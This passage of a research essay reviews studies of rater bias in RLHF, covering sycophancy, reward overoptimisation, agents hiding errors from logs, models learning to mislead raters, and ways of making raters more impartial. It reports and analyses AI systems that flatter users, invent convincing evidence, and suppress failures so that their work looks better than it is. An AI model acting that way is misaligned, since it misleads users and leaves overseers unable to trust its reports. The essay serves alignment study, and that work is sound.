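Training can enlarge that gap. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, or by about 3.3 when λ = 0.1. They also point out that raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts are not independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they supply as much information as 48 independent raters, which makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't reduce it.

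These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they say they have no direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material. The most direct of their five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records of individual raters could check this. They propose that outsiders audit the emotional tone of finished models, but a model may sound warm because its developer wanted it to.

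### Do raters favour flattery?

The older evidence that raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning when the others stayed the same. It correctly predicted 71.3% of verdicts it had not seen, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and raters also rewarded truthfulness, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

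Sharma and colleagues then set flattery directly against truth. They assembled 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each prompt they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. They made the sycophantic answers hard to resist by telling a model to deceive, drawing 4,096 attempts and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. (Whether training on approval leads models to write such answers unasked is a separate question.)

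The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem because the bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", which would be poor answers even to a user who was wrong. Corrections that included an explanation usually beat the sycophantic answers. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 itself was most likely to accept as true, the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

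To see whether people did better, Sharma and colleagues showed five crowd-workers each sycophantic answer beside the explained correction, collecting 1,330 verdicts in all. They reported results for both the average individual and the majority of each five. People tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest that pooling more people's preferences could improve a reward model, but they doubt that non-expert feedback alone can eliminate sycophancy. A majority vote strengthens whichever way individuals already lean, so it makes errors more likely on any misconception that most raters find convincing.

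These crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so nobody was flattering them. The researchers had told them not to look anything up, so their mistakes came from ignorance. The rater in the antibiotics case lacks the knowledge too, but also enjoys the praise. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what raters can't detect but weaker evidence about what they like.

### Agreement with users who are right

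A different weakness of the regression is that an answer may match a user's beliefs because the user is right, and a rater who prefers it in that case isn't rewarding sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. It starts with people's verdicts in three datasets, and also covers AI judges' rubrics and user profiles. An AI grader identifies each claim the user makes and labels it valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreement from 0, a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, an explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether the answer's agreement was inappropriate.

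The gap in the table below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. A positive gap means people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
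| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, choosing among four answers | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and just over 52% in Community Alignment.

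The datasets differ on invalid moral claims, such as a tenant's claim that his negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. Chatbot Arena voters leaned heavily towards the answer that supported the user, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, often about their own situation, whereas Community Alignment may prompt people to think about values.

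This would fit the idea that a personal stake distorts judgement, but the datasets also differ in their topics, their users and the models that wrote the answers. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want correction. When a user there had invited criticism and made an invalid claim of any kind, voters slightly favoured the more challenging answer (a gap of −3.5%).

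The grader also counts both kinds of error from the worked example in the previous section, and its counts show that people's preference for agreement does some good as well as some harm. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were 2.0 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, but 4.1 points less likely to push back against a user who was right. The differences were in the same directions for HH-RLHF (2.3 and 2.5 points) and Community Alignment (0.1 and 0.7 points).

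Much of the apparent taste for flattery in Sharma and colleagues' study now looks like a reasonable preference for agreeing with people who are right. In HH-RLHF, the dataset they analysed, the gap is more than four times as large on valid factual claims as on invalid moral ones. But raters still slightly favour inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and Arena's gap on invalid moral claims is large, at +23.4%. Even Community Alignment is uneven, with a gap of +10.1% on invalid factual claims among its American raters, though this figure is based on only 375 comparisons.

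A reward model could also learn to favour flattery from verdicts that are mostly sound. It is trained on chosen and rejected answers, with no label for whether the user was right. If most users in the data make valid claims, raters will usually choose the answer that agrees with the user, and the reward model may then score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the three datasets. They also relied on an AI grader that may miss some of the users' factual errors, although two other graders gave results in the same direction.

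### People compared with the models that stand in for them

In natural data, the more agreeable answer may also be clearer or better informed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effects of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For jargon, for example, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, the two should differ mainly in jargon. They made 100 such pairs for each feature, collected three human judgements on every pair, and compared these with the verdicts of four reward models and three AI judges.

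People favoured padding and jargon less than the reward models did. They chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the models, and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5%. Both strongly favoured list structure. Across all five features, the models' verdicts conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

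The reward models seem to have exaggerated small patterns in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that data and found that when only one answer used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may often come with expertise, and raters may have been rewarding the expertise. A reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself, which people mostly reject when it adds no substance. Better raters wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the original verdicts may have been right.

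The pattern was different for flattery. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the AI judges between 75% and 85% of the time. The prompts expressed opinions, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, so a response could flatter without endorsing anything false. People may have split evenly because they were comparing a friendly tone with a neutral one and had little preference.

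But the three people who judged each pair agreed only about as often as they would have by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a pair 1 if all three made the same choice and 2/3 if they split two to one, and the average for flattery was 74.1%. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%, or slightly less if some of them declared a tie. Either most of these raters had no view about the flattery, or they had firm tastes that happened to conflict. Finding out which would require showing the same people the same pairs again.

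## Does training on approval teach models to mislead their raters?

Even a small rater error, such as a slight preference for flattery, can have large effects because the model produces many answers during training. Training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common, whatever the reason for their scores.

Suppose 1% of a model's medical answers contain an invented statistic. Raters can't tell it is invented and find it mildly reassuring, so they choose such an answer over an otherwise equal one 62% of the time, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.5. By Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, with the same penalty as before (λ = 0.1), training multiplies the odds of an invented statistic by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so 60% of answers then contain one. Raters now see far more answers of the kind they misjudge, even though they are no more gullible than before.

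### Three rewards and the overoptimisation curve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward:

- The true reward measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Finding it usually takes several experts with no time limit.
- The human reward is the verdict that an individual rater gives in the time available.
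- The training reward is the score that drives the training. It usually comes from a reward model.

In the antibiotics case, the correction earns the higher true reward, but the hurried rater prefers the flattering answer, and the training reward predicts what raters like him will choose. For questions with an answer key, the true reward is a reasonable proxy for approval from the corrected standpoint.

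A model can raise its training reward with answers that people dislike, such as pages of padding, but a developer who reads a few of them will notice. Wrong answers that people like can also raise the reward, and they are harder to catch because the developer may like them too.

The best-known measurements concern the mismatch between the training reward and the verdicts behind it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting human verdicts at every stage of training would have been too expensive. They called this model's preferences the gold standard and used them as labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. At first both scores rose, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.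 This decline is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy's score lowers the true one.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each of two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold scores were

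best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance between the optimised model and the starting one (the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 it is back to 0, the starting model's score.

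Random noise in the reward model can't produce this curve. If the noise varied as much as the answers' true quality did, only half of each apparent gain would be real, but the gold score would still rise. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

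Larger reward models and more comparisons softened the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Both studies, though, used a model's preferences as the standard, GPT-4's in the 2024 study. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a further source of overoptimisation that their experiment leaves out. More comparisons from the same raters would make the reward model better at predicting their verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

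### Raters who see less than the model does

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mistakes that raters make because they see only part of what a model did. For example, a software agent may run many commands while the rater reads only a log. In the paper's mathematical model, the rater works out which events could have produced the log and judges it by their average value, weighted by probability. The rater has fixed values and chooses between logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the only handicap is not seeing everything the agent did.

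In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and now has to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the graphics card. The agent can let errors appear in the log or add a command that suppresses them. A successful installation looks the same either way. Suppose half of all attempts fail. A failure that appears in the log is worth −5, a hidden one is worth −6 because the rater objects to concealment, and not trying is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried, so he values such a log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

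| If the installation fails and the agent ... | the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| lets the error appear | an error message | −5 | −5 |
| suppresses the error | nothing about CUDA | −6 | −3 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 means that the rater prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. If he knew what had happened, he would prefer it only 27% of the time. Since half of all attempts fail, suppressing errors makes the agent's work look 1 point better on average, though it is 0.5 points worse on average. The rater, who judged the work correctly before, now overestimates it by an average of 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A model shows it when its behaviour looks better to the rater than some reference behaviour and the rater also overestimates that behaviour more than the reference. The definition does not require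 intent to deceive.

A more suspicious rater would help here, because the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once he thinks it more than 5/6 likely that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure. But suspicion can also distort the training by replacing one bias with another. Suppose an installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent would do best to stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a missing message conceals a failure values the resulting log at −5.4. Attempting the installation openly loses an average of only 4.5 points to failures, even before counting the occasional success, so the rater prefers it and training selects it. The agent then makes a pointless attempt because it shows that nothing is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means correcting a rater's underestimate at the expense of the work itself.

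They prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever the best-looking behaviour and the truly best behaviour differ, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The proof rests on an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Switching from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if the rater overestimates more or underestimates less. The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect will be or how often real raters are in this position.

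Developers may be able to correct for what raters can't see without changing the raters. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand approved when it seemed to be holding a ball but was only between the ball and the camera. A developer who knew they believed the hand was holding the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four small simulations where standard RLHF failed. A learning procedure that included the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The procedure failed in the CUDA case with even odds, because it couldn't infer from the verdicts how the rater would value a successful installation with errors suppressed.

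Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the idea to raters who can see everything but can't judge it, as when a mathematical proof is beyond their competence. They treat a rater's belief as a list of features he thinks are present, such as "this proof is correct", and attribute his verdict to those features. The work is theoretical. They accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but suggest that large AI models might help approximate them.

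### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people, using two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

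The reading task had 35 raters, all native English speakers and many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programming task had 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

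For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used a task-specific reward model, trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments of this kind without a time limit, and a general one, trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

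| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

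Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase there can't come from the model failing different questions. Raters approved 24.1 percentage points more of these wrong answers in the reading task with the task-specific reward model, and 18.3 points more in programming. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

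The raters spent at least as much time judging outputs after RLHF as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But the outputs had become harder to judge. In the reading task, the original model sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained model's programs were more tangled, so the programmers relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

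Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which was whether the answer was correct or the program passed all its tests. Correctness improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the original effect.

### The re-examination

How far the reading results apply to ordinary RLHF depends on how realistic the flawed reward was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* began as an attempt to build on the experiment. Their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions, so they went through the code to find out why.

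Chandna and colleagues found that neither reward model received the passage, so each could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of the passage during training. They asked GPT-4o whether these fragments were enough to settle the questions, and it judged them insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. A model trained this way can seldom learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write convincing arguments.

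Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not process such long texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions, adding a check that quotations came from the passage. Accuracy after training rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, and the training reward and the true reward rose together.

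The missing text does not fully explain the original pattern of rising training reward and falling accuracy. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the pattern did not return. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference, but they did not test which. This run also does not show that the arguments had become harmless, because a model that guesses can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same. Only a test with people would reveal that.

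Chandna and colleagues ran no such test. They repaired only one of the three setups, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific version to have the same fault, since its reward model also lacked the passage. They found a milder fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of its result.

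In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the flawed reward models as part of the design. They argue that raters with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates this. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they say that many developers with less computing budget than a leading laboratory also cut texts short. They accept that people may disagree about the boundary between intended and unintended deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that people in the earlier study this design drew on could also lack the text, but had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

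The critics have the stronger case. A rater with three minutes and the passage can look up a suspicious quotation. The reward model was supposed to imitate these raters, but it didn't have the passage and so couldn't check any quotations. The reading experiment is therefore close to the extreme case in Lang and colleagues' theory, where approval depends on appearances alone. It gives good evidence that arguments optimised under such a reward can also fool people who have the text, but it doesn't show how much of this effect to expect when the reward model has the relevant facts.

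### Raters' feedback and users' feedback

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in commercial products, but through feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid raters' feedback.

The best-known case of training on users' approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy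 in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations came out well, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

A user who clicks thumbs-up usually judges a single answer to a question about her own life, without guidelines, and often before she knows how the advice turned out. In the antibiotics case, she might approve of the flattering answer on Monday and still be ill on Thursday. A paid rater usually compares two answers to someone else's question and follows written instructions. He has less reason to want praise for the user, although he may be rushed or ignorant. Of Firth's traits, the user has less disinterest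 than the rater, and both may lack knowledge. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding of strong support for users' invalid moral claims among Chatbot Arena's voters.

The distinction also applies to Wen and colleagues' experiment. They trained their general reward model to predict users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and their task-specific one on judgments from recruited judges. Chandna and colleagues repaired only the version based on users' votes. So even a reward built from users' approval can support accurate answers when the reward model is given the text and the question has a definite answer. Many of the conversations in which GPT-4o flattered people met neither condition.

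The fault was also easier to see in the GPT-4o case than in the experiment. Users noticed the flattery and complained within days, but a rater who accepts an invented statistic doesn't know there is an error to report.

### Later evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language directly, comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF on a benchmark called Marketplace. After RLHF, an evaluator gave more than 80% of the answers its top rating, a 48% increase. But the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The top ratings don't show that the evaluator came to believe anything false, however.

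*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models by rewarding them only for changing a listener's beliefs. In games from a test set called Old Bailey, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps when the listener was stubborn. The models gave a neutral listener false information less often. The listeners were apparently simulated, and a reward for changing minds is cruder than one for approval, so the result mainly shows how readily a model invents claims when nothing penalises it.

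In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for assigned positions, some of them false. False statements appeared in 51% of the AI persuaders' conversations and 49% of the human ones. Technically true but misleading statements were less common, and persuaders used them without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. The study did not test training on approval, but if models trained that way mislead similarly, much of what they say will be false in ways that a rater with the source could check. This is one reason to show raters AI-written critiques.

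None of these studies repeats Wen and colleagues' test with people after giving the reward model the information it needs, so the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF with paid raters is still unknown. The programming result is the best evidence that the effect can be substantial, because its reward imitated what raters really do and the critics found only a moderate fault with it. But the result comes from ten students and a small model, and the rise in the students' individual error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

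The theory is easier to defend. A model optimised for a rater's approval will exploit the rater's mistakes if it can find them and if exploiting them is easier than being right. In the repaired experiment, the model became more accurate once it had the text and its reward model could check the answers, which shows how much the second condition matters.

Raters' error rate can rise when a model is trained on their approval, even if the raters themselves don't change. The raters in the first row of Wen and colleagues' table approved 41% of the original model's wrong answers and 65% of the trained model's, with the same skills and three minutes in both cases. A developer who tests a new instruction or a new kind of rater on answers from before training should therefore repeat the test after training, with an answer key that doesn't depend on the raters' approval.

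## Does telling raters to be impartial make them so?

The simplest remedy for biased raters is to add a sentence to their guidelines asking them to be fair. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that his negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. One answer encourages him, and another advises him to complain to the housing authorities and post only what is true. The rater, whose own landlord never repairs anything, sides with the tenant.

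A developer could tell this rater to be impartial. It could instead change the question, asking him not which answer he likes but which one contains a false claim, or which one a chatbot ought to give. Or it could withhold information that could bias him, for example by having him choose a rule for such disputes before he learns whether he will be the tenant or the landlord.

### Asking for fairness

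Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran the classic test of whether asking people to be fair works, in *Considering the opposite*. They recruited people with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier version of the experiment, such people's views had become more extreme whichever side the evidence favoured.

This time the instructions varied, as Stafford (2017) reports in *How to overcome bias*. Some participants were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to imagine themselves as a judge or juror. Others were told to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

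The participants who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those who considered the opposite did not rate studies that supported their views more highly, and their views did not harden. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Participants were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, since the instruction to be fair made the desired result more obvious but had less effect.

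Stafford concludes that people already wanted the truth and lacked a method for finding it. A rater can test the stability of his own judgment by considering the opposite. The rater in the tenant case could ask whether he would accept fake reviews if the landlord were posting them about the tenant. With the antibiotics pair, he could ask whether he would have believed an answer with equally little evidence that said the woman's pills were useless. Asking this might prompt him to look up what antibiotics do, but it wouldn't give him the answer.

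The method may also be weaker against loyalty to an employer. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students played expert witnesses for one side in a child sexual abuse case. Telling them to consider arguments for and against the hypothesis did not remove their bias. That instruction differs from Lord and colleagues' strategy, because someone can list arguments on both sides and still give more weight to those on his own side. Raters who compare their employer's model with a competitor's are in a similar position.

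Other ways of motivating people have a mixed record. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reports that financial incentives had no effect on discrimination based on attractiveness. Making people feel accountable for their decisions reduced favouritism towards their own group in an allocation task, and committing to criteria in advance eliminated gender bias in a hiring task.

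A narrow instruction can also work. In a mock trial that Axt and To describe, participants heard unflattering information about a defendant and were then told to ignore it as inadmissible. They thought he was more aggressive than other participants did, but they were no more likely to find him guilty. They corrected their verdict but not their impression, as Hume said people often do.

Warning raters about a particular bias can make them overcorrect. According to *Reactance to Transgressors*, people who learn that something may be biasing them typically adjust their judgement in the other direction, and they often go too far because they can't tell how large the bias is. Suppose a warm tone adds 0.4 to an answer's Bradley-Terry score, so that raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If they are warned about warmth, guess that its effect is 1.0, and subtract that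 much, they will choose the warmer answer 35% of the time. The error has changed direction and grown from 10 percentage points to 15. A general request to be fair is less likely to cause overcorrection, since raters don't learn from it which way to adjust.

Guidelines might work better if they combined principles with practice. In one experiment in Axt and To's review, training in logical reasoning helped only when people received both abstract principles and specific examples to practise on. But all this evidence is indirect, because participants judged research, defendants and job applicants rather than chatbot answers.

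### Changing the question

A developer might hope to avoid partiality by asking people only for facts and applying the rules itself. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people to apply the rules. They invented a dress code, a school meals policy, an apartment building's dog rules and a forum's comment rules. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

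For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people judge every item in each of two conditions:

- In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the features.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

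The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 underlying features less often. Among meals that people found contentious, 63% received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions.

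Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. Telling the descriptive group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close it. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, did not significantly change the normative verdicts. The order in which people gave their verdict and their reasons also made no significant difference.

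Their suggested explanation is that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A mistaken factual answer only misdescribes the world, but a mistaken verdict may harm someone. We can put this in numbers. Suppose a person thinks that a violation has probability p, and regards a wrongful accusation as c times as bad as a missed violation. Accusing has an expected cost of c(1 − p) and not accusing has an expected cost of p, so the person should accuse only if

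p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrongful accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for finding a violation is 50%. If a wrongful accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that a meal is high in sugar can then reasonably answer yes when asked whether it is high in sugar and no when asked whether it breaks the rule.

The choice of question also affected the models the researchers trained. Models trained on descriptive labels predicted people's normative verdicts less accurately and wrongly found more violations under all four codes. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

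Asking only for facts therefore introduced a new bias towards harshness, compared with people's own verdicts about the rules. Which verdicts come closer to the corrected standpoint is less clear. The lenient ones might reflect proper caution about harming someone, or they might go too easy on a rule-breaker. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before giving a verdict, and they point out that juries usually don't have to report their factual findings first.

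The direction of the gap may not carry over to preference data. A rater who rejects the encouraging answer about fake reviews isn't accusing anyone, and approving it could harm the landlord. Chatbot Arena's voters also answer something closer to which item they like, a question Balagopalan and colleagues didn't ask.

Röttger and colleagues, whose work Balagopalan and colleagues discuss, instead distinguish a descriptive paradigm from a prescriptive one. In the first, a developer wants to record the variety of people's beliefs, for instance about which comments are hateful. In the second, the developer wants every rater to apply one belief, such as the definition in a platform's detailed content guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines should make raters more consistent, but if the guidelines contain a mistake, every careful rater will repeat it. Balagopalan and colleagues would class both paradigms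 as descriptive in their own sense, because raters in both judge whether a comment is hateful, not directly whether it breaks a rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues say that developers seldom disclose exactly how they collected their labels, and want them to publish the prompts they gave raters. Without those prompts, an outsider can't tell whether a rater who chose an encouraging answer enjoyed it, thought it was accurate, or thought a chatbot ought to give it.

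### What raters believe about the model

Raters who know they are choosing what a model ought to do may still disagree about its abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers it because he expects perfect driving, and training produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge.

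They argue that raters should judge with the best achievable model in mind, even if that model will make mistakes. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a wrong belief leads the rater to misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be as large as 10δ.

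In simulations with an agent that sometimes moved at random, training on a simulated rater's preferences usually worked best when the rater had accurate beliefs about the agent's errors. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed it never did gave better results than an accurate one.

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs affect their preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. A second group watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

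People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that if we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious in about 65% of such pairs, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident about.

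The crash video may have lowered people's opinion of this car and also made them think about danger in general. Their written comments suggest that it at least lowered their opinion of the car, since GPT-4 rated those comments as less favourable to it than the comments of people who had seen the safe video. The experiment doesn't show whether a written instruction would have the same effect.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limits, or regularly showing them its current behaviour. Either step would correct raters' ignorance of the model rather than their partiality. An impartial rater who expects a chatbot to get doses wrong might still prefer "ask a pharmacist" to a correct dose, and telling him to be impartial would not change that.

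### Withholding the rater's own position

To remove partiality, a developer may need to withhold information from raters instead of telling them to be impartial. The best-known version of this idea is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. They can't favour the rich or the talented for selfish reasons, because they don't know whether they will be either. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explores ways to reduce bias, taking inspiration from the veil and from psychological research on deliberate ignorance.

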